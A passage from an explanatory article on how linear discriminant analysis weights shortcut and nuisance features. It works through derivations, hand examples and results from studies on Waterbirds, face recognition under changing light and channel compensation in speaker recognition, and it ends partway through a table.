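# How class-separating projections treat shortcut and nuisance features in classifier training

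## What class-separating projections compute

A class-separating projection turns an example with many measured features into one number, or a few, so that examples with different labels land far apart and examples with the same label land close together. The standard method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936) to tell species of iris apart. People use LDA as a classifier or to compress data before another method classifies it. In both uses, the projection depends on whatever correlates with the labels in the training data, and some of those correlations may not hold once the classifier is in use.

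Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training photographs almost every waterbird has water behind it and almost every landbird has land. The bird's body is a *core feature* because its relation to the label holds in both training and deployment. The background is a *shortcut feature* (many papers say "spurious feature") because it correlates with the label in the training data but may not in deployment. The photograph's brightness is a *nuisance feature* if it varies from picture to picture but has the same average for waterbirds and landbirds.

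### Groups and benchmarks

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of this case called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests) from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds were on land backgrounds.

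Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The shortcut matches the label in the *majority groups*, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The other two are the *minority groups*. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 photographs. The *agreement rate* p is the share of training examples in which a two-valued shortcut matches the label, here 0.95. When both labels are equally common and the shortcut matches equally often in each, the correlation between shortcut and label is ρ = 2p − 1, or 0.9 when p = 0.95.

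When groups are this uneven in size, a classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one of them. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the test groups weighted by their share of the training data, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and shortcut value, was 60.0%.

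Other benchmarks have the same structure. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is whether the hair is blond and the shortcut is gender; blond men supply only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI the label states whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which crowdworkers tended to write into contradictions. CivilComments consists of online comments with the label toxic or not toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained an ordinary text classifier on it and measured 90.6% accuracy overall against 53.3% in the worst group. (They write ρ for the agreement rate p, so their figures need converting.)

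All of these results come from neural networks. LDA is far simpler, so one can calculate exactly how it treats a shortcut.

### Two kinds of scatter and one ratio

Write x for the column of feature values of one example, μ_k for the mean of class k, n_k for the number of examples in it, and μ for the mean of all n examples. The *within-class scatter* collects the deviations of examples from their own class mean, and the *between-class scatter* collects the deviations of the class means from the overall mean:

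S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in class k) (x_i − μ_k)(x_i − μ_k)ᵀ

S_B = Σ_k n_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

The within-class and between-class scatter matrices are both square, with a row and a column for each feature. A diagonal entry is a sum of squares for one feature, and an off-diagonal entry measures how two features vary together. When the between-class matrix weights each class by its size n_k, the two matrices add up to the total scatter S_T, which is computed without the labels.

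A projection onto one direction w replaces each example by the single number wᵀx. The within-class scatter of those numbers is wᵀS_W w and their between-class scatter is wᵀS_B w. Fisher's criterion is the ratio

J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w,

and LDA picks the w that makes it largest. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher’s Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, quotes the question as Fisher first put it: which linear function of four flower measurements maximises the ratio of the difference between species means to the standard deviation within species? For two classes J is the square of that ratio, up to a constant.

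The solution takes three lines. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives S_B w = J(w) S_W w. With two classes, write δ = μ₁ − μ₀ for the difference of the means; then S_B = (n₀n₁/n) δδᵀ, and S_B w is a multiple of δ whatever w happens to be. So S_W w must be a multiple of δ too, and therefore

w = S_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

up to a length that does not matter, since stretching w leaves J unchanged. The formula needs an invertible S_W, and S_W has no inverse when features outnumber examples.

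Fisher's direction depends only on the class means and the within-class scatter. Li and colleagues derive the same direction by modeling each class as a Gaussian, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and assigning each example to the class that makes it more probable. Mardia notes that Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution, and that the rule is optimal when the measurements are normal. A background that is either land or water is not normally distributed, so the formula still applies to it but is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

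With K classes there are at most K − 1 useful directions. Each class contributes one vector μ_k − μ to S_B, but the vectors, weighted by class size, sum to zero, so the last one follows from the rest. Fisher's three iris species therefore allow two directions, and Mardia reports that the first alone misclassifies only 2 of 150 flowers. With more than one direction, the choice of criterion to maximise matters. Cunningham and Ghahramani (2014) point out in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* that the usual eigenvector solution does not in general give the best set of mutually perpendicular directions, although many users assume it does.

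With two classes, this complication disappears, but the projection has only one axis. A waterbird classifier therefore has to represent both the bird's body and the background on that axis.

### Ten photographs by hand

This example uses five waterbirds and five landbirds, each with two features. The body score c, based on the bill and feet, averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The background s is +1 for water and −1 for land. This is the *standard scale*, on which the two levels of a feature are −1 and +1. The waterbirds have body scores of 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1; the first four have water behind them and the fifth has land. The landbirds have the same values with the signs of both features reversed. The agreement rate is 0.8, so ρ = 0.6.

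The class means are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6), so δ = (2, 1.2). Within each class the body scores deviate from their mean by −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives a sum of squares of 1, or 2 over both classes. For the background, four waterbirds lie 0.4 above their class mean and one lies 1.6 below it: 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2, or 6.4 over both classes. The cross-products cancel. S_W therefore has 2 and 6.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and

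w = (2/2, 1.2/6.4) = (1, 0.1875).

The projection is c + 0.1875s, and the threshold between the classes is zero. The *relative shortcut weight* r is the weight on the shortcut divided by the weight on the core feature, both on the standard scale, and here it is about 0.19.

The background gets a nonzero weight because it slightly improves class separation in these ten photographs. Fisher's criterion is 5 with the body score alone and 5.56 with the background added at its best weight. The criterion doesn't distinguish gains that will hold on new photographs from gains that won't.

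The size of r determines which birds in the minority groups the classifier gets wrong. A waterbird on land has s = −1, so its projected value is c − r. The classifier misclassifies it whenever its body score, c, is below r. With r = 0.19, this happens only to the least typical waterbirds.

### Whitening, and two other directions

The inverse matrix in the formula can be understood geometrically through whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Multiplying every example by S_W^(−1/2) whitens the within-class scatter, so the classes are, on average, equally wide in every direction. The denominator of Fisher's criterion is then the same for every direction of a given length, so the best direction is along the line joining the class means, where they lie furthest apart. Converting this direction back to the original coordinates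 multiplies it by S_W^(−1/2) again, which gives S_W⁻¹δ. Cunningham and Ghahramani solve the two-class problem with the same substitution.

In the example, whitening divides the body score by √2 ≈ 1.41 and the background by √6.4 ≈ 2.53, so the means then differ by 1.41 and 0.47. Converting these differences to weights on the original features divides them by the same two numbers again, which gives 1 and 0.1875, as before. When the features do not vary together within classes, each weight is therefore the difference in means divided by the within-class variance. A feature with twice the within-class standard deviation and the same difference in means gets a quarter of the weight.

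Without the whitening, the projection is the *difference-in-means direction*, w = δ. In the example this is (2, 1.2), so r = 0.6, which equals ρ. The two are equal whenever the classes are balanced and the features are on the standard scale, because the class means of the shortcut lie at ±ρ and those of the core feature at ±1. This makes ρ a natural reference point. A projection *keeps* a shortcut if r is not zero, *suppresses* it if r is below ρ, and *amplifies* it if r is above ρ. On these ten photographs, LDA both keeps and suppresses the background.

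Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the labels. Its first direction is the one along which the whole dataset has the greatest variance. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) shows how similar PCA and LDA are mathematically. Since the between-class scatter S_B is the total scatter S_T minus the within-class scatter S_W, Fisher's criterion equals wᵀS_T w / wᵀS_W w − 1. Both methods therefore maximise wᵀS_T w, but PCA fixes the length of w and LDA fixes the within-class scatter wᵀS_W w. Depending on the data, the two directions can be identical or perpendicular.

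For the ten photographs, the total scatter is 12 for the body score and 10 for the background score, with a cross-product of 6. The first principal component of this scatter matrix has r ≈ 0.85. PCA gives heavy weight to the background because the background scores vary a lot and vary together with the body scores.

A new waterbird on land with a body score of only 0.5 gets an LDA score of 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31, which is positive, so LDA classifies it correctly. The difference-in-means direction gives it 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and misclassifies it as a landbird. The first principal component, with the threshold at zero, makes the same error.

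The methods differ even more in how they respond to a change of units. Recording the background as ±10 instead of ±1 multiplies the difference between its class means by 10 and its within-class variance by 100, so its LDA weight falls to a tenth of its previous value. The product of weight and feature is unchanged, so every photograph keeps the same projected value. The other two directions do not compensate in this way. The table gives r after converting the background back to the standard scale.

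| Direction | r, background recorded as ±1 | r, background recorded as ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Difference in means | 0.60 | 60 |
| First principal component | 0.85 | 165 |

Any invertible linear change of the features also leaves the projection wᵀx unchanged. If x becomes Ax, then δ becomes Aδ and S_W becomes AS_W Aᵀ, and A drops out of wᵀx. This matters in practice because features seldom come in natural units, and projections onto the difference-in-means direction depend heavily on the units chosen.

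### LDA as a regression on the labels

Least-squares regression on the class labels also gives the LDA direction, and this derivation best explains why a shortcut gets the weight it does. Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, assigned n₀/n to every member of one class and −n₁/n to every member of the other, then fitted these numbers by ordinary least squares as if they were measurements. The numbers sum to zero across the sample, and the two classes' values are one unit apart. Any other pair of distinct numbers gives the same direction, provided the regression has a constant term.

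The least-squares coefficients b satisfy

S_T b = (n₀n₁/n) δ.

The matrix on the left is the total scatter, since the regression treats all examples as one sample. But for two classes S_T = S_W + (n₀n₁/n) δδᵀ. Put that in, move the second term to the right, and the equation becomes

S_W b = (n₀n₁/n)(1 − δᵀb) δ.

The right-hand side is a number times δ, so b is a multiple of S_W⁻¹δ, the LDA direction. Fisher also showed that δᵀb is the R² of the regression, the share of the variation in the labels that the features account for, so the factor 1 − δᵀb is positive unless the fit is perfect.

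The total and within-class covariance therefore give the same direction, differing only in length. Someone who whitens a dataset without using the labels, then takes the direction between the class means, has carried out LDA. For the ten photographs, solving with the total scatter (12 and 10 on the diagonal, 6 off it) gives weights in the ratio 12.8 to 2.4, and 2.4/12.8 is again 0.1875.

A coefficient in a multiple regression measures what a feature adds once the other features are known, and LDA weights can be read the same way. With the labels coded as +1 and −1, a regression on the background alone gives it a coefficient of 0.6. Part of the background is predictable from the body score, with a slope of 6/12 = 0.5. Subtracting that part and regressing the labels on the remainder gives a coefficient of 1/7, about 0.14, because the body score already contains most of the background's information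 about the label. The body score's own coefficient falls only from 0.83 to 0.76 when the background is included.

The weight LDA gives a shortcut therefore also depends on the other features. If the body scores spread twice as far around their class means (0, 2, 0, 2 and 1 for the waterbirds) and the backgrounds stay the same, the background's coefficient rises from 0.14 to 0.33, the body's falls to 0.44, and r rises to 0.75. Because r is now above ρ = 0.6, LDA amplifies the shortcut it previously suppressed.

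## How nuisance variation within classes is suppressed

Suppose that brightness, the nuisance feature in the waterbird example, varies independently of the body score within each class. Write v_c for the within-class variance of the body score, v_n for that of brightness, and Δ for the gap between the two class means of the body score. (Using variances instead of sums of squares changes only the length of w.) Brightness has the same average in both classes, so the difference of the means is δ = (Δ, 0). The within-class covariance matrix has v_c and v_n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and

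w = (Δ/v_c, 0).

The class-separating projection gives brightness no weight, however much it varies, because the class means coincide along it. Whitening shrinks its spread to match that of every other direction but doesn't separate the means. PCA's first component, by contrast, points along brightness once v_n exceeds the total variance of the body score, which is v_c + Δ²/4 for classes of equal size.

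The difference-in-means direction also gives brightness a weight of zero when the classes have the same mean brightness, but means estimated from a limited number of photographs never coincide exactly. With fifty photographs per class, a body score with v_c = 1 and Δ = 2, and a brightness with a standard deviation of 10, the average brightness of the two classes typically differs by about 2 by chance. The difference-in-means direction then becomes (2, 2), which weights brightness as heavily as the body score. Whitening corrects this in LDA by dividing each entry by its variance, which gives (2, 0.02).

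If the projected values are normally distributed in each class and the threshold is halfway between the true class means, the error rate of each projection is Φ(−g/(2s)), where g is the gap between the projected means, s is the standard deviation within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The body score alone gives an error rate of 15.9%. LDA, using the true variances, gives 16.0%. The difference-in-means direction gives 46%, which is close to guessing.

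### When the nuisance shares noise with the core feature

Strong light may also change how the bill and feet look, and so raise the body score of any bird photographed in it. Brightness and the body score then vary together within each class. Let c, which until now stood for the body score itself, be their within-class covariance. The covariance matrix has c off the diagonal, and multiplying its inverse by δ = (Δ, 0) gives

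w ∝ (v_nΔ, −cΔ).

Brightness now has a nonzero weight, although its average is still the same in both classes. Dividing the weights by v_nΔ makes the projection equal to the body score minus c/v_n times the brightness. Since c/v_n is the slope of a regression of body score on brightness within a class, LDA is using brightness to estimate how far the light has pushed the body score up or down, and subtracting that amount. This reduces the within-class variance from v_c to v_c − c²/v_n. The gap between the classes stays at Δ because the average brightness is the same in both. Statisticians call a feature like brightness a *suppressor variable* because it contains no information about the label by itself but removes noise from a feature that does.

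Let v_c = v_n = 1, c = 0.8 and Δ = 2. The projection is then the body score minus 0.8 times the brightness. Its within-class variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The error falls from Φ(−1) = 15.9% for the body score alone to Φ(−1/0.6) = 4.8% for the projection.

This gain depends on the covariance staying the same. If brightness and body score no longer vary together in deployment, perhaps because a new camera corrects its exposure before the software computes the body score, the subtraction has no shared noise to remove and only adds noise. The variance of the projection becomes 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, and the error rises to about 21.7%, higher than without brightness. The table gives the errors for other values, with both variances held at 1.

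| Covariance in deployment | Error, body score alone | Error, LDA weights fitted at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 21.7% |
| −0.8 | 15.9% | 27.9% |

As long as v_n does not change, the break-even point is half the training covariance. A nuisance feature can therefore harm a classifier in deployment even if it never correlated with the label. Checking the class means or the agreement rate of any shortcut would not reveal the problem, because the change is in how two features are related within the classes.

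LDA's direction satisfies S_W w ∝ δ, and each entry of S_W w is proportional to the within-class covariance between one feature and the projected value. The entry of δ for a nuisance feature is zero, so the projected value is uncorrelated with every nuisance feature within classes. LDA gives a nuisance feature zero weight if it is independent of the other features, but if it shares noise with the core feature, LDA gives it a nonzero weight to cancel the nuisance variation that the core feature brings into the projection.

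### Why a large weight does not show that a feature carries class information

A linear classifier can give a large weight to a feature that contains no signal, because that feature helps cancel noise in another. This makes the weights an unreliable guide to where the information is, but people often use them as one. Neuroscientists do so when they train a classifier on brain recordings and then look for the sensors with the largest weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The sensors therefore get equally large weights, 1 and −1, although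 the second records none of the signal.

The next example uses LDA. The class means lie at +1.5 and −1.5 on the informative channel and at zero on the uninformative one. The within-class variances are 1.02 and 0.15, respectively, and the covariance is −0.30. By the formula above, the weights are proportional to 0.15 and 0.30, so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. This weighting is useful because the LDA projection has a correlation of 0.92 with the label in the simulated data, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone and 0.04 for the uninformative one.

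The factor of two is partly due to units. The uninformative channel has a much smaller spread, so it needs a larger weight to have the same effect. After both channels are rescaled to a within-class variance of 1, the uninformative channel's weight is 0.77 times the size of the informative channel's. With one core and one nuisance feature, this ratio always equals the size of their within-class correlation, so it can't exceed 1. A ratio of 0.77 is still large enough to mislead someone who reads weights as evidence of class information.

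Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels on a square grid, with a class signal in two corners and a much stronger disturbance that overlapped it in one of them. They fitted logistic regression, another linear classifier, to 100 such datasets of 1,000 measurements each. The weights were large in a corner that contained only the disturbance, and they were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The correlation between the weights and the true map of the signal was 0.44. Penalising large weights raised it only to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty.

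Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, a = Σ_x w. They call the result an activation pattern, and each entry is the covariance between one channel and the classifier's output. In the simulation, these patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map. For two-class LDA, the pattern is the difference in class means, δ, up to scale, because the total scatter times w is a multiple of δ, as the regression derivation showed. The pattern's entry for every nuisance feature is therefore zero, whatever the feature's weight.

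The pattern shows which features differ between the classes, but not how heavily the classifier relies on them. In the ten photographs of the previous section, the pattern is proportional to δ = (2, 1.2), so the background's entry is 0.6 times the body score's, but the background's weight is only 0.19 times the body score's. The pattern would be the same for any set of LDA weights with the same class means. Someone checking a classifier for shortcuts therefore needs both the pattern, to find features that go with the label, and the weights, to work out what happens when one of those features changes on its own.

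### Faces under changing light

Face recognition provided an early large-scale test of nuisance suppression, with thousands of pixels in place of two features. The class is the person and the nuisance is the light. Pictures of one face under different lamps often differ more than pictures of two faces under the same lamp. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, compared PCA, whose components are known as Eigenfaces in this field, with LDA, which they named Fisherfaces. (Because there are more pixels than pictures, they reduced the data with PCA before applying LDA.)

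Light is a convenient nuisance for a linear method. For a matte surface without shadows, all pictures from one viewpoint lie in a three-dimensional subspace of the space of possible images, whatever the direction of the light. A projection can therefore avoid most of the variation by avoiding a few directions. Suppose that lighting moves an image along a single direction u of length 1, with variance τ² among the pictures of each person, and that every pixel also has independent noise of variance σ². For two people, the inverse covariance then shrinks the part of w that lies along u by the factor

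σ²/(σ² + τ²),

compared with training pictures that all had the same light. The parts of w at right angles to u stay as they were. If lighting varies with nine times the variance of the noise, the projection is a tenth as sensitive to it.

In their first experiment, Belhumeur and colleagues used 330 pictures of five people, taken with the lamp in different positions. They fitted each method to 30 pictures with the lamp within 15 degrees of the camera axis, then tested it on 65 pictures with the lamp at 45 degrees. The classifier assigned each new picture to the person whose training picture was nearest after projection. Eigenfaces with ten components got 27 of the 65 pictures wrong (41.5%), and Fisherfaces got 3 wrong (4.6%). When the training set also included pictures with the lamp at 75 degrees, the error rate at 45 degrees fell to 33.9% for Eigenfaces and to zero for Fisherfaces.

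A second database had pictures of 16 people in ten conditions each: with and without glasses, with the lamp in three positions, and with five facial expressions. The researchers removed one picture at a time, fitted the projection to the rest, and classified the removed picture. They tested both full-face pictures and pictures cropped closely to the eyes, nose and mouth. The table gives the errors for all five methods. "Raw pixels" compares pictures without any projection, and "linear subspaces" fits a separate three-dimensional subspace to each person's pictures.

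| Method | Lamp at 45°, trained on frontal light | Lamp at 45°, trained on frontal and extreme light | 16 people, close crop | 16 people, full face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces | 41.5% | 33.9% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| Eigenfaces without the first three components | 27.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% | 10.8% |
| Raw pixels | 33.9% | 21.5% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Linear subspaces | 9.2% | 1.5% | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| Fisherfaces | 4.6% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.6% |

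The comparison with linear subspaces is more informative than the one with Eigenfaces. The linear subspace method relies on a physical model of lighting, and when only the lighting changes, it does nearly as well as Fisherfaces, with a difference of three pictures in the first column. When expressions and glasses also vary, the model no longer holds and the method's error rises to 21.6%. Fisherfaces use LDA, which estimates the directions of variation from the labelled pictures and so needs no theory of the nuisance. Its projection gave little weight to the area around the mouth, which changes with expression, and relied more on the nose, cheeks and brow.

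Dropping the first three principal components was a popular remedy for lighting variation at the time, because these components were assumed to capture it. This improved results in every test, but they remained far worse than LDA's. The largest components mix lighting with identity, so removing them discards some of both.

Which variation counts as nuisance depends on the labels. When Belhumeur and colleagues used LDA to recognize people, glasses were part of the variation to suppress. In another test they made wearing glasses the class, so the person's identity became the nuisance. They used 36 pictures, half of them of people wearing glasses, and classified each person's pictures after training only on pictures of other people. A single LDA direction had an error rate of 5.3%, against 52.6% for ten principal components, which are computed without the labels.

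These are small experiments, and the test pictures show the same people as the training pictures. Belhumeur and colleagues made no claim about larger databases. The gap between LDA and PCA is too wide to be due to chance in a few pictures, but the exact error rates are not a reliable guide to face recognition in general, then or now.

### Recording channels in speaker recognition

Speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person. Their main nuisance is the channel (the handset, microphone and telephone line), which changes from one recording of a speaker to the next. In the 2000s, many systems represented each recording as a long vector and classified it with a support vector machine (SVM), a maximum-margin classifier that uses similarity scores between pairs of vectors. In *Speaker Recognition with Session Variability Normalization Based on MLLR Adaptation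 Transforms* (Stolcke, Kajarekar and colleagues, 2007), for example, the vector came from the adjustments that a speech recogniser makes to fit a speaker's voice. Work on compensating for the channel in these systems goes back at least to *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition* (Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell, 2004).

Within-class covariance normalisation (WCCN) is the whitening step of LDA on its own. *Generalized Linear Kernels for One-Versus-All Classification* derives it without using Fisher's criterion. The paper defines the similarity between recordings x₁ and x₂ as x₁ᵀRx₂, then chooses the matrix R that minimises upper bounds on the rates of false positives and false negatives. Under certain conditions, this R is the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which LDA also uses.

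In *Within-class covariance normalization for SVM-based speaker recognition*, Hatch, Kajarekar and Stolcke (2006) had feature vectors too long for a reliable estimate of the whole covariance matrix, so they used PCA to split the features into a small set of main directions and a large remainder. They whitened only the main directions, then appended the remainder with its own weight. This lowered the equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) by up to 22% compared with their previous system. It also did substantially better than whitening the main directions and discarding the remainder, so the remainder still held information about the speaker.

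Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007) point out in *NAP and WCCN* that nuisance attribute projection (NAP), like WCCN, models the channel with the covariance of recordings within speakers. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the independent directions of variation. WCCN divides each direction by its standard deviation, while NAP deletes the few directions with the most variation and leaves the others unchanged.

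In the brightness example with v_c = v_n = 1 and c = 0.8, the direction of greatest within-class variation is the sum of body score and brightness. NAP deletes this direction and keeps the difference between them, with weights of 1 and −1, which gives an error of 5.7%. LDA uses weights of 1 and −0.8 and has an error of 4.8%. NAP gets most of the benefit, but it loses some accuracy because the deleted direction also contained half of the squared distance between the class means.

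To estimate the within-speaker covariance, developers need several recordings of each background speaker. These speakers are usually not the people the system must recognise, but the estimate still works if channels distort all voices in roughly the same way. On the evaluation data that the US standards institute NIST released in 2005 and 2006, Kajarekar and Stolcke found WCCN more sensitive than NAP to the choice of background speakers. Dehak, Dehak and colleagues (2007), in *Linear and non linear kernel GMM supervector machines for speaker verification*, reached an equal error rate of 6.3% on the 2006 data with NAP. Their strong system also normalised the speaker models and used a non-linear similarity score, so the figure does not isolate NAP's contribution.

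LDA became more practical when the vectors became shorter. Joint factor analysis, an earlier approach, modelled speaker and channel in separate spaces. Najim Dehak's group found that the channel space also contained information about the speaker, as a direction that NAP deletes can. Kanagasundaram et al. (2013) recount that this finding motivated the i-vector, a compact summary of a recording that keeps speaker and channel variation together in one space. Channel variation then had to be removed at a later stage, and Dehak's group tested LDA, WCCN and NAP for that purpose. Speaker recognition has since moved to vectors that neural networks learn, and these linear corrections for SVMs and i-vectors are mostly of historical interest.

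### Nuisances that did not vary in training

In both fields, suppression worked because the training data contained the same person under several lighting conditions or on several channels. If the nuisance does not vary within classes, τ² is zero, so the shrinkage factor above is 1 and the projection keeps its full sensitivity to the nuisance.

In the brightness example, a covariance of 0.8 arises if the noise in the body score consists of 0.8 times the brightness plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If all the training photographs have the same brightness, the body score is less noisy, and a classifier that uses it alone has an error of 4.8% on them. The error rises to 15.9% in deployment, where the brightness varies. If the brightness had also varied in training, LDA would have learned to subtract it and kept the error at 4.8%. This difference would not show up in a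 test set taken at the same constant brightness as the training photographs.

A shift in one direction can cause even more errors. If every photograph in deployment is brighter by 1.25 units, every body score rises by 1, which puts the average landbird exactly at the threshold. The classifier trained at constant brightness then mistakes half of all landbirds for waterbirds. The classifier trained on varied brightness subtracts the shift and makes no additional errors.

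LDA pools the within-class scatter of all classes, so in principle it can suppress a nuisance even in classes where it doesn't vary, provided the nuisance varies in other classes and affects all of them in the same way. The class means are a weak point, because a person photographed under only one lamp has a class mean that includes the lamp's effect. Belhumeur and colleagues left open whether their method could handle such people. Speaker recognition systems had the same problem with new kinds of recordings. In *Domain Adaptation via Within-Class Covariance Correction in I-Vector Based Speaker Recognition Systems*, Glembek, Ma and colleagues (2014) corrected the within-class covariance that LDA uses, both for unseen kinds of recordings and for training sets whose parts contain different speakers.

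The 0.6% error rate of Fisherfaces on full faces also depends on hair and background staying nearly constant across each person's pictures. The full pictures included the outline of the head and hair, and each person sat for all ten in a single session in front of a plain background. Hair therefore differed between people but hardly at all between pictures of the same person, which made it an excellent feature by Fisher's criterion. Belhumeur and colleagues expected far more errors if hairstyles or backgrounds had varied, perhaps more than on the closely cropped faces.

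## How much weight a shortcut receives

LDA gives weight to a nuisance feature only when doing so helps cancel noise in another feature. A shortcut gets weight even if its noise is uncorrelated with the noise in other features, because its class means differ. The size of that weight depends on how often the shortcut matches the label and how noisy the shortcut and the core feature are.

### Deriving the weight

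Let y be the label, +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. On the standard scale, the body score is y plus noise of variance σ_c². The background level is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it equals y with probability p. The measured background is this level plus noise of variance σ_s². Assume for now that the two noise terms are independent.

Among waterbirds, the body score has mean 1 and variance σ_c². The background has the level +1 in a share p of the photographs and −1 in the rest, so its mean is p − (1 − p) = ρ. Its variance is σ_s² plus the variance of the levels around ρ, which is

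p(1 − ρ)² + (1 − p)(1 + ρ)² = 1 − ρ².

Landbirds have the same variances and the opposite means. The difference in class means is therefore δ = (2, 2ρ), and the within-class covariance matrix has σ_c² and σ_s² + 1 − ρ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. LDA divides each difference by its variance, and the relative shortcut weight is

r = ρσ_c² / (σ_s² + 1 − ρ²).

The ten photographs from the first section have σ_c² = 0.2, σ_s² = 0 and ρ = 0.6. The formula gives 0.12/0.64 = 0.1875, as before.

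If every photograph agreed with its label, the level would be constant within each class and the term 1 − ρ² would be zero. A waterbird on land lies 1 + ρ from the class mean of the background, compared with 1 − ρ for a waterbird on water. Working out the two parts of the sum above shows that the disagreeing photographs contribute a share p of the total, so at 95% agreement, 5% of the photographs supply 95% of this variance.

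Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, prove a special case of this formula. Their subject is active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. If d is the share of examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label, their lemma puts the LDA weights in the ratio

1 : (1 − 2d)σ² / (σ² + 4d(1 − d)).

Since d = 1 − p, 1 − 2d equals ρ and 4d(1 − d) equals 1 − ρ². Their lemma is therefore the formula for r with both noise variances equal to σ².

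The lemma assumes two equally common labels, normally distributed noise with the same variance in both features, no shared noise, and a labelled sample drawn at random from the pool. It also assumes that the shortcut disagrees with the label equally often in both classes and in fewer than half of all examples. Normality is needed only to convert r into error rates. Equal class sizes aren't needed if the agreement rate is the same in both classes and ρ is defined as 2p − 1.

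The result does change if the background agrees with the label more often in one class than in the other. Suppose that 95% of waterbirds are on water but only 50% of landbirds are on land, and that the classes are the same size. Half the difference between the background's class means is then 0.95 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.45. The background levels have a variance of 0.19 among waterbirds and 1 among landbirds, or 0.595 on average. With σ_c² = σ_s² = 0.25, r is 0.45 × 0.25/(0.25 + 0.595) = 0.13. Using the average agreement rate of 72.5% in the formula would give 0.11, which is slightly too low.

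The same expression applies to a maximum-margin classifier fitted to whitened data, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Their data have a core feature and a shortcut with equal noise, plus more pure-noise features than examples. As the dataset grows, the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight approaches ρσ²/(1 + σ² − ρ²) on the standard scale. With so many features, the classifier can place every training example at the same distance from the boundary. Its output then equals the label on every example, so it is also a least-squares fit to the labels, and such a fit gives the LDA direction.

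### When LDA suppresses the shortcut and when it amplifies it

LDA amplifies the shortcut when r is above ρ. Dividing the formula by ρ turns this into the condition

σ_c² > σ_s² + 1 − ρ².

A shortcut is amplified only if the core feature varies more within classes than the shortcut does. The shortcut's variance includes variance from cases where it is wrong, so either noise or frequent errors can keep it from being amplified.

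If the two features are equally noisy, the condition cannot hold. LDA then suppresses the shortcut at every agreement rate below 100% and gives it the same weight as difference-in-means at 100%. The lemma of Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues therefore covers only suppression and does not show that LDA is always the safer projection.

The table shows how this works for σ_c² = σ_s² = 0.25, with the threshold at zero and normal noise. A minority example has an average projected value of 1 − r on the correct side of the threshold, and a standard deviation of √(σ_c² + r²σ_s²). Its error rate is therefore

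Φ(−(1 − r)/√(σ_c² + r²σ_s²)),

and for the majority groups 1 + r replaces 1 − r.

| Agreement rate | r for LDA | Majority error, LDA | Minority error, LDA | Minority error, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.6% | 10% | 38% |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0.4% | 19% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.85 | 0.2% | 41% | 49% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |

The training set for the last row has no minority examples, so the error shown is what minority examples would have in deployment. A classifier that used only the body score would have an error of 2.3% in every group.

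At 95% agreement, LDA lowers the overall training error from 2.3% to 1.3% by making the majority groups easier to classify, but it raises the error on the minority groups to eight times its previous level. LDA still does far better on the minority groups than the difference in means. That advantage shrinks as the agreement rate rises, and most of it disappears between 95% and 99%, where the variance from disagreement drops from 0.19 to 0.04 and becomes small compared with the noise of 0.25.

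The results are very different when the core feature is noisy and the shortcut is clear, as when the birds are small and blurred but the backgrounds fill the picture. With σ_c² = 1 and σ_s² = 0.01:

| Agreement rate | r for LDA | Overall training error, LDA | Minority error, LDA | Minority error, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 42% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 5.0% | 99.9% | 46% |
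| 99% | 19.8 | 1.0% | almost 100% | 49% |
| 100% | 100 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 50% |

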